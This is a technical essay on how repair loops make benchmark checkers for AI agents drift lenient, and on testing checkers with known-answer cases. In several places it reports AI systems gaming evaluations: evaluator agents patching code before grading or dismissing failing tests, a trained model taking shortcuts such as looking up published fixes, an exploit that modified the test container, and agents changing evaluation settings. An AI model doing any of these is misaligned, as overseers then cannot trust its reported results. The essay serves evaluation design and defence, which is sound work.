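| Before any repair | 60 | 40 | 90.0% | 58.0% | 6.9% |
| Every disagreement loosens the checker | 3 | 112 | 88.5% | 70.9% | 15.8% |
| Attribution screens out three quarters of the 72 | 3 | 58 | 93.9% | 65.5% | 8.9% |
| Attribution screens out all 72 | 3 | 40 | 95.7% | 63.7% | 6.3% |

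The judge is right about 95% of the correct runs and 80% of the wrong ones. Because the failed runs include six times as many wrong runs as correct ones, 72 of its 129 disagreements with the checker are the judge's mistakes. If the loop acts on all 129 disagreements, the checker becomes less accurate and the reported rate rises to 70.9%.

With attribution that screens out three quarters of the mistakes, the checker improves from 90% to 93.9% accuracy. Its reported rate, however, moves from 2 points below the true 60% to 5.5 points above it. This happens because the two types of error push the rate in opposite directions:

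$$\text{reported rate} - \text{true rate} = \frac{A - R}{N},$$

where $A$ is the number of wrong runs accepted, $R$ the number of correct runs rejected and $N$ the number of runs. Before the repairs, the 40 and the 60 largely canceled out. The loop then removed nearly all the false rejections, so little was left to offset the false acceptances. Even perfect attribution leaves the rate 3.7 points too high.

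The reported success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether repairs have helped. A developer who compared the agent's scores before and after the repairs would see a 7.5-point gain even though the agent hadn't changed. Like the earlier calculation, this example assumes that each repair changes only one verdict.

### Reviewing only the runs that failed

The loop in the example leaves out the 580 runs that passed. If it included them, and the judge was as accurate on them as on the failed runs, the judge would fail 32 of the 40 wrong runs and 27 of the 540 correct ones. If attribution again screened out three quarters of the judge's mistakes, about seven of the 27 would get through. The checker would then reject about 10 correct runs and accept 26 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 96.4% and a reported rate of 61.6%. These figures are probably optimistic, since the judge may miss the same mistakes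 as the checker. If the judge caught only half of the 40, the reported rate would be 62.8%, still much closer to the true 60% than the original loop's 65.5%.

People also review in this one-sided way. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks for a language model that extracted named entities from tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes several candidate checks for each and keeps those that best match the user's grades. At the end, the practitioners looked at a table of results for 100 outputs. All but one looked for outputs that a check had failed, to see whether the failure was unfair. The other went through the outputs one by one to see whether the checks had missed anything bad.

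This is direct evidence of the habit, but the study didn't measure whether the habit made the checks too lenient. The evidence of leniency from repair loops is also indirect, because Wei and colleagues don't report how many of their repairs loosened a checker.

### Writing criteria with the run in view

A model that has just read a run may write criteria that fit it. If the agent booked a table for 7:30 when the task asked for 7:00, the model may write "books a table for the evening" and then pass the run. To avoid this tailoring, which they report noticing during development, Rosset and colleagues write criteria from the task alone. They don't measure the effect of tailoring separately. They attribute about half of their judge's gain in kappa to better criteria, but that figure covers several other changes too.

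Software testing researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. A test needs an expected result, and older test generators such as EvoSuite get one by running the program and recording what it does. This is a sensible way to detect later changes in a working program, but if the program has a bug, the tool records the buggy behavior as the expected result.

Language models could in principle work out the expected result from a description of what the program should do. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou et al., 2024) found that the models tended instead to write tests that captured what the program actually did. They did better when the names of tests and variables resembled those a developer would choose, presumably because such names give clues to the program's purpose. Their tests still exposed more artificially inserted faults than EvoSuite's did.

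Part of the explanation may be what the models are given as input. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) surveyed methods that use a model to write expected results. About 75% of them gave the model the program under test, and only 30% gave it a specification. The usual ways of judging such tests don't expose the problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that researchers often check whether a test passes and whether it exercises the changed code. A test that expects the faulty behavior meets both criteria when run on the faulty code.

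In a repair loop, the agent's final state plays the role that the program plays in the testing studies. A coding model that reads this state while editing the checker can copy the agent's mistake into the check, and the loop then accepts the edit because the checker passes the run. This is an inference by analogy, since the studies cover ordinary code and not checkers for agents. A simple precaution would be to have the coding model draft the corrected requirement from the task text before it opens the final state.

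### Taking one strong agent as the norm

Developers may also treat a strong agent's habits as requirements. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, built a system that deliberately does something similar. A language model scores each answer on criteria such as correctness and clarity, and a small program combines the scores. To find more criteria, the model compares the agent's answers with a larger model's, without being told which is which. A difference that recurs on at least three prompts can become a criterion.

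One criterion found this way rewarded answers that named a specific technical mechanism as the cause of a problem. It came only from coding prompts, and the paper calls the preference for such answers a hypothesis that nobody had independently verified. When the researchers made one answer in each pair vaguer about the cause, the grading program picked the more specific answer in only 12 of 24 cases. An update cut the criterion's weight from 10% to 3% but did not remove it. The system grades open-ended answers rather than final states, so it is only indirect evidence about checkers.

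Taking one agent as the norm can also make a checker too strict, as could happen in VeriEvolve if the strong agent misread a task. It can also make comparisons between agents unfair. Suppose a second agent also gets 600 of 1,000 runs right but took no part in the repairs. It benefits as much as the first agent from the corrected false rejections, and the original checker would have accepted 40 wrong runs from each. But the second agent doesn't make the 18 mistakes that the repairs caused the checker to accept from the first. It therefore scores 63.7% and the first agent 65.5%, even though they are equally good. If every disagreement had loosened the checker, the gap would be 7.2 points.

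### Giving one model several roles

If the agent, the judge and the repairer are the same model, they are likely to share mistakes that never show up as disagreements. Similarly, when one model both diagnoses a problem and approves the repair, nothing independent tests its diagnosis. A failed repair in Xu and colleagues' work illustrates this.

The agent, a small Qwen model, had to find $\mu_2(j)$ in the equation

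$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} i^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (2j-1)\,\mu_2(j).$$

Each square $i^2$ is the sum of the first $i$ odd numbers, so the number 1 appears in all $n$ squares, 3 appears in $n-1$ of them, and so on. The agent correctly derived $\mu_2(j) = n - j + 1$. A larger Qwen model scored the answer 0 for correctness and requested a repair, with the false diagnosis that the function must not depend on $n$.

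The agent deleted its derivation and returned only the final formula, unchanged. The larger model now gave the formula full marks for correctness, and the total score rose from 0.167 to 0.95. The system accepted the revision. A separate evaluator later preferred the original, which explained the answer.

An earlier update to the grading program had increased this mistake's effect on the score. The updated program gave correctness more weight, so the revision gained 0.783 points instead of the 0.25 it would have gained under the old program. The updated program had replaced the old one after winning 19 held-out comparisons against it and losing two. An update can thus improve a grader on its test cases and still amplify an error that those cases don't cover.

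This is indirect evidence of checker drift, because the repair changed an answer and not a checker, but the parallel is fairly close. In a repair loop, a coding model could respond to a mistaken diagnosis by deleting the disputed check, and the disagreement would disappear just as the objection to the derivation did. Such failures were not typical of the system. Of 94 revisions that the updated program accepted on one benchmark, an outside judge preferred the revision in 73 cases and the original in seven, and called the other 14 ties.

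*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, describes AI agents that evaluated whole software projects written by other models and sided more openly with the models they graded. Some fixed bugs in the code before grading it. Some ran the project's own tests when they should have written new ones. Others dismissed failing tests, arguing that the program's different behavior was acceptable. A repairer that accepted such an argument would loosen the checker.

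The projects came from six models by different developers, so a shared model probably isn't the only cause. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. After the team changed the instructions to address it, the evaluator's ranking of projects correlated more closely with the ranking by their original tests, rising from 0.49 to 0.56. However, the evaluator became slightly worse at picking the best project.

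### Training the agent against the repaired checker

Drift does more harm when a developer uses the checker to train the agent. In the worked example, screened repairs made the checker more accurate but also raised the share of wrong runs among those it passed from 6.9% to 8.9%. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat the runs that pass, including the wrong ones.

*The Verification Horizon* reports what this pressure can do even when the checker stays the same. It compares two training runs on coding tasks, both with unit tests as the checker. In the second run, a monitor also read each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained without the monitor passed about 78% of tasks, but more than half of those passes involved a shortcut that the monitor flagged, leaving only 36.5% of tasks passed cleanly.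 The model trained with the monitor passed about 66%, nearly all of them cleanly. Judged by the tests alone, the model trained without the monitor would look about 12 points better, even though it had far fewer clean passes.

The monitor both shaped the second model's training and measured the result. The second model may therefore have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect, so its true rate of clean passes may be below 65%. The gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

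This experiment shows how training exploits gaps in a checker. It doesn't show how repairs create those gaps, because no repair loop loosened the tests. But training and repair could easily reinforce each other. Training favors work that satisfies the checker, including wrong work that looks right. If the developer then uses the trained agent's runs for the next round of repairs, the judge will probably pass more of the wrong runs that the checker still rejects. In the worked example, the count of 72 would rise, and the checker would loosen further.

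### The case for letting checkers change

There are good arguments against responding to this drift by writing the checker from the task text and never changing it based on what agents do.

People often don't know their own criteria until they see some outputs. In Shankar and colleagues' study, five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. One who graded outputs first found rules missing from the model's instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples beforehand. The researchers call this "criteria drift", and they doubt more time would have ended it, because new outputs keep raising new questions. If they are right, for many tasks no one can write a complete checker in advance.

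A checker can also become useless without anyone changing it. As agents improve, they all meet the easy criteria, which then no longer separate good work from better work. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, addresses this by writing new criteria for each set of answers. A model reads a question and eight answers from the agent in training, then writes weighted yes-or-no criteria that should tell them apart. Part of its reward is

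$$R = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m (1 - \bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m},$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$ and $\bar v_m$ is the share of answers that meet it. A criterion that all eight answers meet earns nothing, and one that four of them meet earns the most.

Letting a model see the answers when it writes criteria worked well, though it is almost the opposite of Rosset and colleagues' rule that criteria should come from the task alone. An agent trained with criteria from an 8-billion-parameter model that saw the answers had a 67.1% win rate on the AlpacaEval2 benchmark, compared with 58.5% for an agent trained with criteria from a 235-billion-parameter model that saw only the question.

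To test what happens when the criteria writer falls behind the agent, the researchers trained it further after the first round, using either the improved agent's answers or the original agent's. The improved agent's answers helped the writer more, while further training on the original agent's answers could make it worse. The updated writer then trained a better agent than the previous version did on all four benchmarks. A developer who keeps repairing a checker on the same frozen runs might face a similar problem.

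*The Verification Horizon* makes the most general version of the argument. Any checker only approximates what people want, and a stronger agent will find more places where the approximation fails. The paper concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as the agent improves, so checking has to develop with it. The monitor is its best example. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read new runs, favoring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and added recurring shortcuts to the list. A fixed list would have missed any shortcuts the agent discovered later. The team also found that tasks an agent never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests, which is a good reason to keep looking for false rejections.

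### What would satisfy both sides

These findings are strong evidence against freezing a checker forever, but weaker evidence for letting the agent's behavior set the standard. The Qwen team's monitor checked new runs to catch more shortcuts, so its updates made grading stricter. DynamicRubric ranks answers to the same question against one another, which suits training. But a benchmark has to apply the same standard to every agent, so its criteria can't change with each set of answers.

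DynamicRubric also needs a standard from outside the loop, because the formula for $R$ gives the same reward to a criterion that only good answers meet and one that only bad answers meet. It therefore applies each set of criteria to other answers already ranked by quality, and rewards the model if the resulting scores reproduce that ranking. The model doesn't see these answers when it writes the criteria. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranking reward and 52.7% without $R$. The outside standard added only 1.2 points, but this test compared single training stages and didn't measure whether criteria drift over many rounds.

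Both sides could probably accept a loop in which people use the agent's runs to find questions about the task, then settle them from the task text or with its author. Practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted some changes that would meet this standard and others that would not. They had all asked for outputs without hashtags. After seeing some outputs, one realized that "Nike" shouldn't count as a name if the tweet said "#Nike", while another wanted to keep the name and drop only the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol. The outputs exposed a real ambiguity, and either interpretation would be fine once the author had written it into the task. Two others had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing that the model often broke this rule, they wanted to require it of most items only. Relaxing the rule for that reason is drift,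 unless they had never really needed every item to be a proper noun.

Developers can settle some questions before any run exists. For a task such as "buy organic blueberries, or non-organic if there are none", Rosset and colleagues write criteria for both branches in advance and use the run only to find out which branch applies. The criteria they add after reading a run cover harmful side effects, such as an item in the shopping cart that the task didn't ask for, so these additions can't excuse the agent.

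When a requirement does change, the developer should regrade every agent's frozen runs. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a grading guide partway through a pile of assignments and then regrade the earlier ones. Regrading also shows whether a change that seemed fair for one agent passes another agent's wrong work.

The outside standard has to keep growing as well. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) describes an AI agent that repairs software for checking computer networks until the software passes a set of test scenarios. For one new feature, the software at first failed 100 of 316 scenarios. Each time the repaired software passed them all, a test generator read its code and wrote new scenarios, and in every experiment the software failed some of these. Because the generator works from the checker's code, a developer can look for gaps this way without using an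 agent's behavior as the standard. But the checker may still have gaps when the generator stops finding failures.

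## Testing a repaired checker on cases with known answers

A repair can end a disagreement by making the checker accept almost anything. To check for this, a developer needs known-answer cases, which are outputs or final states whose correctness someone has established without relying on the checker.

### Why passing the reference proves little

A repaired checker must pass the reference solution. However, a checker that passes everything would also do so, as would one that accepts only an exact copy of the reference. The usual second test is an empty attempt, in which the agent does nothing, and the checker must fail it. *Anchor* (2026) describes both tests for ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in business software. On every task, replaying the reference earned full marks and doing nothing earned zero.

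Real agents rarely submit either a copy of the reference or nothing. A useful test set therefore also contains near-misses, which are wrong in one small way and must fail, and equivalents, which are correct but differ from the reference and must pass.

| Case | Correct verdict | Bad checker that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Pass | One that fails everything |
| Empty attempt | Fail | One that passes everything |
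| Near-miss | Fail | One that only looks for signs of work |
| Equivalent | Pass | One that compares the work with the reference |

Yin and colleagues describe a quick test of the known-answer cases. They imagine one checker that passes every answer, one that fails every answer and one that passes only the reference. If the cases can't expose all three, they are too weak to test a real checker.

The empty attempt needs some care because an agent that does nothing often still leaves a file that came with the task. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment contains a placeholder program that always returns the center of the plate, whatever the signals are. One generated checker tested only whether the answer was a valid point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. Another simulated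 damage at three points and required the program to find them, which the placeholder couldn't do. Shi and colleagues report that weak checks can give a blank template or an unedited original file a score above 80%.

### Cases for the photo-tag task

In the darktable task, four of the ten criteria concern the tag batch_processed. The frozen run that exposed the bug can serve as the reference once someone has confirmed that the run is correct. Most of the other cases are small edits to a copy of that run. For example, deleting one row from the tagged_images table in library.db removes the tag from one image and changes nothing else.

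The table below shows how many of the ten criteria each state should pass and how many each of three checkers would mark as passed. The checkers are the original, which looked for tag names in the wrong file, the hypothetical bad repair described earlier, which counts a crashed query as a pass, and the actual repair. The counts follow from the queries Wei and colleagues published, assuming the six criteria about imports and ratings work and the checker finds images by file name.

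| Final state | Correct count | Original checker | Crash counts as pass | Actual repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frozen run | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Images imported in reverse order, with an unrelated tag already in the library | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing done | 0 | 0 | 1 or more | 0 |
| Images imported and rated, no tag | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Tag attached to img_001 and img_002 only | 9 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
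| Tag called "batch-processed" on all three | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Nested tag "archive\|batch-processed" on all three | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Stars of the first two images swapped | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The state with two tagged images exposes the bad repair. It also shows why the cases need a correct verdict for each criterion. The original checker is right to fail the run in this state, but it fails four criteria when only one should fail. Judged only by whether the whole run passes, it gets every wrong state in the table right, because it can never pass a run that involves a tag.

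Each of the other two images should also have a version of this near-miss. Otherwise, a gap like the one in the first structure_mirror checker could go unnoticed.

The nested tag with a hyphen appears to expose a bug that remained after the repair. The query finds nested tags by matching names against the pattern "%|batch_processed". In an SQL pattern, an underscore matches any single character, so a hyphen also matches. The plain tag "batch-processed" correctly fails because the query compares plain names exactly.

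The correctly spelled nested tag "archive|batch_processed" should stay out of the set until the task's author decides whether it counts, because until then it has no known answer. It is also safer to create the states in darktable itself where practical, since a hand-edited database may be inconsistent in ways the application would never allow.

Conversational tasks allow similar edits. In one banking case, a correct run verifies the customer's identity and logs the verification before handling a card application. Zhang and colleagues removed only the logging call. One generated checker still passed the edited run because the customer had mentioned a date of birth.

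### Scale AI's corruption test

In September 2026, Shi and colleagues at Scale AI published a test of this kind on office work such as spreadsheets and financial memos. Coding models had written 603 checkers, all of which gave the reference solution full marks. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in each deliverable for 38 tasks, an error that would make the document worthless to a client.

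None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted document, and 25 gave it full marks. In the other 13, part of the checker detected the error, but the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. The post doesn't explain how the 603 checkers relate to these 38. Presumably the 603 are small checks, about 16 per task, that together make up a task's score.

The 25 and the 13 need different repairs. In the 25, nothing tested the number properly, so someone has to add or correct a check. In the 13, the test existed but the arithmetic buried it. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$ and verdict $v_i$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and the weights add up to 1, the score is

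$$S = \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

so failing one item costs only that item's weight. Shi and colleagues recommend what they call a hard gate for the few facts on which the whole document depends. The score becomes $S = g \sum_i w_i v_i$, where $g$ is 0 if any of these facts is wrong and 1 otherwise. The partial scores remain available for training, but a memo with the wrong headline figure gets nothing.

This result is compatible with the 99.5% agreement between the company's checkers and its judge, because that figure covers only items that the judge passed. If the judge detects a corrupted number, it fails the item, so the error that 25 checkers missed could not have lowered the figure.

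Scale AI sells training data and evaluations, and the 38 tasks come from one of its own training datasets. The result is more believable because it reflects poorly on the company's own generated checkers. But Scale AI uses it to promote its process for building checkers, which includes corruption tests, and reports no scores for checkers that have been through that process. The tasks also aren't a random sample, so the 0 out of 38 result is a reason to run the test on one's own checkers, but it doesn't reliably predict how they will do.

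### Five gates for the test set

Known-answer cases can be wrong too. An edit meant to damage the work may leave it correct, or the set may never touch one of the checker's conditions. Zhang and colleagues, whose system Veritas generates checkers, needed trustworthy verdicts to compare them with. They therefore used a benchmark's official checker only on tasks and cases that had passed a series of gates:

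1. The official checker passes the reference solution in the researchers' own environment. If it doesn't, they exclude the task as a setup problem and don't count a bug.
2. The set contains some cases that the checker passes and some that it fails.
3. After someone deletes one check from the checker, the verdict on at least one case changes.
4. Whenever the checker's verdict differs from the intended one, a person decides whether the case or the checker is at fault. Nobody may quietly drop the case.
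5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

They ran all five on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench and its scientific offshoot TB-Science, they ran only the first, second and fourth. They removed two of 140 SWE-bench tasks, both from the mathematics library SymPy, because the tasks' verdicts changed between repeated runs.

Deleting a check is a form of mutation testing, in which a developer plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests detect. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. A fault that no test detects has "survived", which suggests that a test is missing. Here the checker is the program and the known-answer cases are the tests. If someone deletes the check on img_003's tag from the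 darktable checker and no verdict changes, the known-answer cases don't include a state in which only that tag is missing.

Some deletions survive for a harmless reason. Darktable's checker tests whether the tag exists and whether each image has it. An image can't have a tag that doesn't exist, so deleting the first check never changes whether a whole run passes, whatever states the developer adds. Software testers call such a change an equivalent mutant, a term unrelated to the equivalents in the test set. More often, a deletion survives only because another check fails the same case.

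Yin and colleagues applied 1,410 such changes to the checkers behind their 222 tasks. They deleted checks, replaced conditions with automatic passes and altered how the checkers treated missing tests. Their cases exposed every change. They counted a change as exposed only if both versions of the checker returned a proper verdict and the verdicts differed, so a crash didn't count. This rule makes sense for any checker that, like darktable's, reports a crash as a fail.

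Deciding mismatches by hand takes the most work, but Zhang and colleagues' results show why it is needed. On Terminal-Bench, they made 133 damaged versions of reference results, either by cutting the reference script short or by making a simple edit to an output file, such as multiplying a number by 1.1, deleting a record or changing "greater than or equal to" to "greater than". The official tests passed 44 of the 133, but 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of the task. In some, the part cut from the script had only printed a message. On TB-Science, 41 of the 46 damaged versions that passed were also correct. A repair loop that treated every damaged version that passed as a false acceptance would have made the checkers reject correct work.

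### Bugs in published checkers

The same cases revealed bugs in official checkers that people had written and released.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Bugs confirmed by running a case |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accepted a near-miss; on 24 others an empty run passed the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 gave full marks to an incomplete patch |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accepted wrong work or rejected correct work |
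| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accepted a defective output |
| TB-Science | 39 | 3 accepted a defective output |

For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues created near-misses by leaving out one required action or changing one value to a neighboring one. On the 33 tasks with a near-miss problem, the checkers caught on average only 53% of them. The other 24 are airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. On 23 of these, the checker tested only the database and gave that agent full marks. To repair this, a developer has to make the checker test what the agent told the customer, because a more careful database comparison would still pass an agent that did nothing.

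On DeepSWE, removing a single line instead of a whole block of changes still produced full marks on 50 tasks. On at least 18 of those, the line was a comment or documentation, so Zhang and colleagues report only the figure for blocks, which is 36. They treat any patch missing a block as incomplete, but some blocks may also be unnecessary, so this figure could be slightly too high.

Agents' Last Exam has a separate checker for each task, totaling about 43,000 lines of code. A language model read the code and, for each condition, tried to write a near-miss just outside it and an equivalent just inside. It reported 723 suspected bugs. A second model, told to reject anything doubtful, kept 158. The researchers turned 70 of these into solutions and ran them. The runs confirmed 36 bugs and refuted two. One solution failed to run, and 31 runs were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't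 get full marks in the researchers' environment. A model's list of suspected bugs is evidently a poor basis for repairs until someone has run the cases. The count of 27 faulty tasks is also a minimum. Including the unconfirmed bugs that the second model kept would raise it to 62.

Some confirmed bugs are severe. One checker for a data-processing task compared five totals but never tested which customer a transaction belonged to, so assigning every transaction to "unknown customer" earned full marks. Another searched an analysis script for five text patterns and passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers. A third was too strict and gave zero to standard commands for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on computing clusters.

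Yin and colleagues screened 267 tasks and excluded all 37 from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the code that read the test results had a bug that counted skipped tests as passes.

### Why generated and official checkers err in opposite directions

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated checkers mostly reject correct work, while official ones more often accept wrong work. The first claim has strong support. On Terminal-Bench, the checkers that Veritas generated rejected 97% of the empty runs and 89% of the damaged results that the official tests had rejected, but passed only 45% of the reference solutions. Checkers generated by seven general-purpose coding tools using the same model passed between 30% and 42%. These figures count a missing verdict as wrong, but Veritas left only seven of 189 cases without one. Yin and colleagues' results for 19 models, described earlier, also support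 the first claim, though three researchers worked on both papers, so the two aren't fully independent.

When a checker rejects a correct solution, the usual cause is a condition that the model writing the checker added because it looked reasonable. In one airline task, a silver member books a basic-economy flight and wants to use her full free baggage allowance, which is one bag. The model didn't have access to the airline's policy. It searched the database, found no basic-economy booking with a bag, and required zero bags. The checker failed the agent that had correctly booked one. In a shop task that Yin and colleagues examined, the checker identified office items with a list of keywords that left out "Headphones", so it rejected all nine correct solutions.

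Models usually test the checkers they write, but often with work that shares the checker's mistaken assumption. Yin and colleagues describe a checker for the web framework Django that rejected permitted changes to certain source files. The model's own test solution passed because it edited a different file. More near-misses wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because a wrong patch can violate both the unjustified condition and a real requirement. The checker is then right to reject the patch, and the condition looks useful. An equivalent that violates the condition but is still correct would expose it. For each condition in the checker, the developer can look for the sentence in the task that requires it. If there is none, the developer can build correct work that breaks the condition.

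The claim about official checkers is plausible but less secure. The author of an official checker normally has a reference solution and makes sure that it passes, so the worst false rejections disappear before release, while nothing forces the author to try wrong work. But the audit was also much better at finding leniency than strictness. It excluded tasks whose reference solution failed, and it built no deliberate equivalents for DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench or TB-Science. Rejection was the intended verdict for damaged results, so when an official checker rejected one, nobody checked whether it was still correct. The τ²-bench cases did include equivalents, and no checker rejected one, but they were easy, such as the reference with an extra read-only call. Among the 158 suspected bugs in Agents' Last Exam, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Auditors tend to find the kind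 of error that their cases can expose, and OpenAI's reviewers, who examined SWE-bench for overly strict tests, found them in most tasks.

A checker that a model wrote from the task text should be tested on equivalents first, and an official checker should probably be tested on near-misses first. After a repair, either one should be tested on both. The results should appear as two numbers, the share of correct cases passed and the share of wrong cases failed. For a single score, Yin and colleagues add the two percentages and subtract 100, so a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The best of their 36 combinations of model and coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 75.8% of correct cases and failed 90.4% of wrong ones, for a score of 66.2.

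### Separating the author of the checker from the author of the cases

When one model writes both the checker and the passing state, it can misunderstand the task the same way in both. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CUA-Gym* that a model that has built the finished state also tends to write a checker that retraces its own steps and doesn't test whether the task is complete. In their system, one agent builds the starting and finished states, and another writes the checker without access to the first agent's scripts. The second agent can still inspect the finished state, so its checker may depend on some accidental feature of that state. The main test inside the loop is whether the checker distinguishes the finished state from the starting one, which amounts to testing it on the reference and the empty attempt. Later filters, including trial runs by another agent, have to catch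 the checker's remaining faults.

In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, Wang and colleagues present CUA-SEE, which goes further by having two agents audit each other. The system repeatedly turns desktop tasks into harder ones and must adapt the checkers each time. One agent breaks the new task into separate requirements and writes a check for each. A second agent, working in isolation, completes the task in its own way to produce a passing state. It then reviews the checks for missing requirements, trivial tests and wrong expected values, while the first agent audits the passing state, as described earlier. The checker must fail the starting state and pass the finished one, and each check must also fail on a state built to violate it. If the application's data can't show whether a requirement holds, the agent must record the gap rather than substitute a weaker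 test, such as whether a file exists.

This arrangement helps with careless errors and with checks fitted to one solution. It helps less with misreadings that both agents share.

The researchers compared the resulting checkers with human judgments on 400 runs by the agent Kimi K2.6. The checkers and humans agreed on 84.0% of the runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the four rounds. They disagreed on the other 64 runs, even though the validation process includes a passing state and deliberately wrong ones. The disagreements the researchers audited came mainly from application data that the checkers couldn't read, requirements that the checkers covered only in part, and fields that didn't match what the checks expected.

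### What constructed cases can't show

The gap between the constructed states and those 400 runs is to be expected. Zhang and colleagues write that their gates show that a checker separates the cases they built, "not every candidate an agent could produce". VeriEvolve's checkers were likewise perfect on the constructed states but not on those that agents produced.

If a checker rejects all of $n$ wrong attempts drawn at random from an agent's real work, its false acceptance rate on such work is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 30 attempts would put it under about 10%. Near-misses that someone made up don't support such an estimate, however many there are, because they aren't a random sample and the checker's author has often thought of the same mistakes.

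Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, measured how much test results can depend on where the cases come from. Their system tests agents in software whose data changes during the task, for example when a clinic moves an appointment, and separate code then re-checks each verdict from the stored records. They tested this process with deliberately corrupted records. It accepted none of the 26 designed from the rules alone, but it caught only 25 of the 39 from an external generator. Simple checks of the logs caught just four of those 39. The corruption methods probably differed in difficulty, so the origin of the cases may not explain the whole difference. But a developer who had stopped after the first 26 would have thought the process close to perfect. At least some of the near-misses should therefore come from a person or model that has read the task but never seen the checker.

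## Rules for accepting, freezing and stopping repairs

Known-answer cases show which verdicts a repaired checker gets wrong. The developer must still set an acceptance rule, which defines the results that prevent a proposed repair from replacing the current checker. The developer must also decide which files a repair may change, who approves it, how long an accepted checker stays unchanged, and when to stop repairing.

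Zhang and colleagues recorded many of these choices while improving Veritas, their system for generating checkers. They accepted four edits in 32 rounds. The edits were meant to improve Veritas itself rather than any single checker. After each edit, Veritas wrote new checkers for a set of benchmark tasks, and the researchers measured how well the new checkers' verdicts agreed with those of the benchmarks' official checkers.

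### What a repair may change

Wei and colleagues let their coding model edit only the checker, its commands and their documentation. Zhang and colleagues enforce similar limits with a simple program, which rejects any edit to a file outside an approved list of instruction files and run settings. It also rejects an edit if the new lines mention a task, a benchmark or a subject area, use vocabulary from a reference solution, or add a number without a stated reason. Edits above a size limit are rejected too. The program checks each edit before the edited version runs, so rejecting one takes almost no compute.

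The filter is meant to stop edits that raise agreement by memorizing particular tasks. It can't stop an edit that describes a task closely without naming it. It would also need changes for repairs to a single checker, which has to contain names from its own task, as darktable's checker has to contain batch_processed. The suspicious values there are those that occur in the frozen run but not in the task text. For example, darktable gives each tag a number, and a repair that looked for the number from the frozen run could reject the next correct run. A developer can search each repair for such values automatically.

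Zhang and colleagues also keep the code that writes checkers separate from the code that scores them, and neither loads the other. The model that writes a checker therefore can't access the official verdicts, even if it ignores its instructions.

### Keeping the graded agent away from the checker

The agent under test must have no write access to the checker, its settings, the software that runs it or the recorded results. Otherwise, a pass may mean only that the agent changed one of these, and even a perfect repair won't help. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The official checkers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and relied on the output. OpenAI says some of its AI agents changed evaluation settings on its research computers in July 2026.

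It is safer to stop the agent, copy the final state out of its sandbox and run a clean copy of the checker on that state. Unit tests have to execute the agent's code, so a separate process should record the verdict. If the same model serves as agent and repairer, it should have permission to edit the checker only during the repair stage.

### Three acceptance rules in 32 rounds

Before starting, Zhang and colleagues divided each benchmark's tasks into fit, validation and test sets. They split the 89 usable tasks of τ²-bench into 43 fit, 19 validation and 27 test tasks, and those of SWE-bench Verified into 98, 42 and 60. They ran each edited version on the fit and validation tasks, holding back the test tasks, and used only the validation results to decide whether to keep the edit.

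The people or models proposing edits changed during the loop, and so did the acceptance rule.

| Rounds | Who proposed edits | What an edit had to achieve | Edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | A model | Average agreement rises, no benchmark gets worse and the regression checks pass | 2 |
| 12–25 | The researchers | The gain on a benchmark exceeds its usual random variation, and a second run agrees | 2, each for one benchmark |
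| 26–32 | The researchers, except in round 26 | The gain passes a significance test and a confirmation run | 0 |

In the first phase, the model received only total counts of each kind of failure, which made it harder to tailor an edit to one task. Both edits accepted in this phase apply to every benchmark. One tells Veritas to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct work from wrong work, and the other tells it to check its own output. The two later edits changed how Veritas delivers checkers for the MCP-Atlas and DeepSWE benchmarks.

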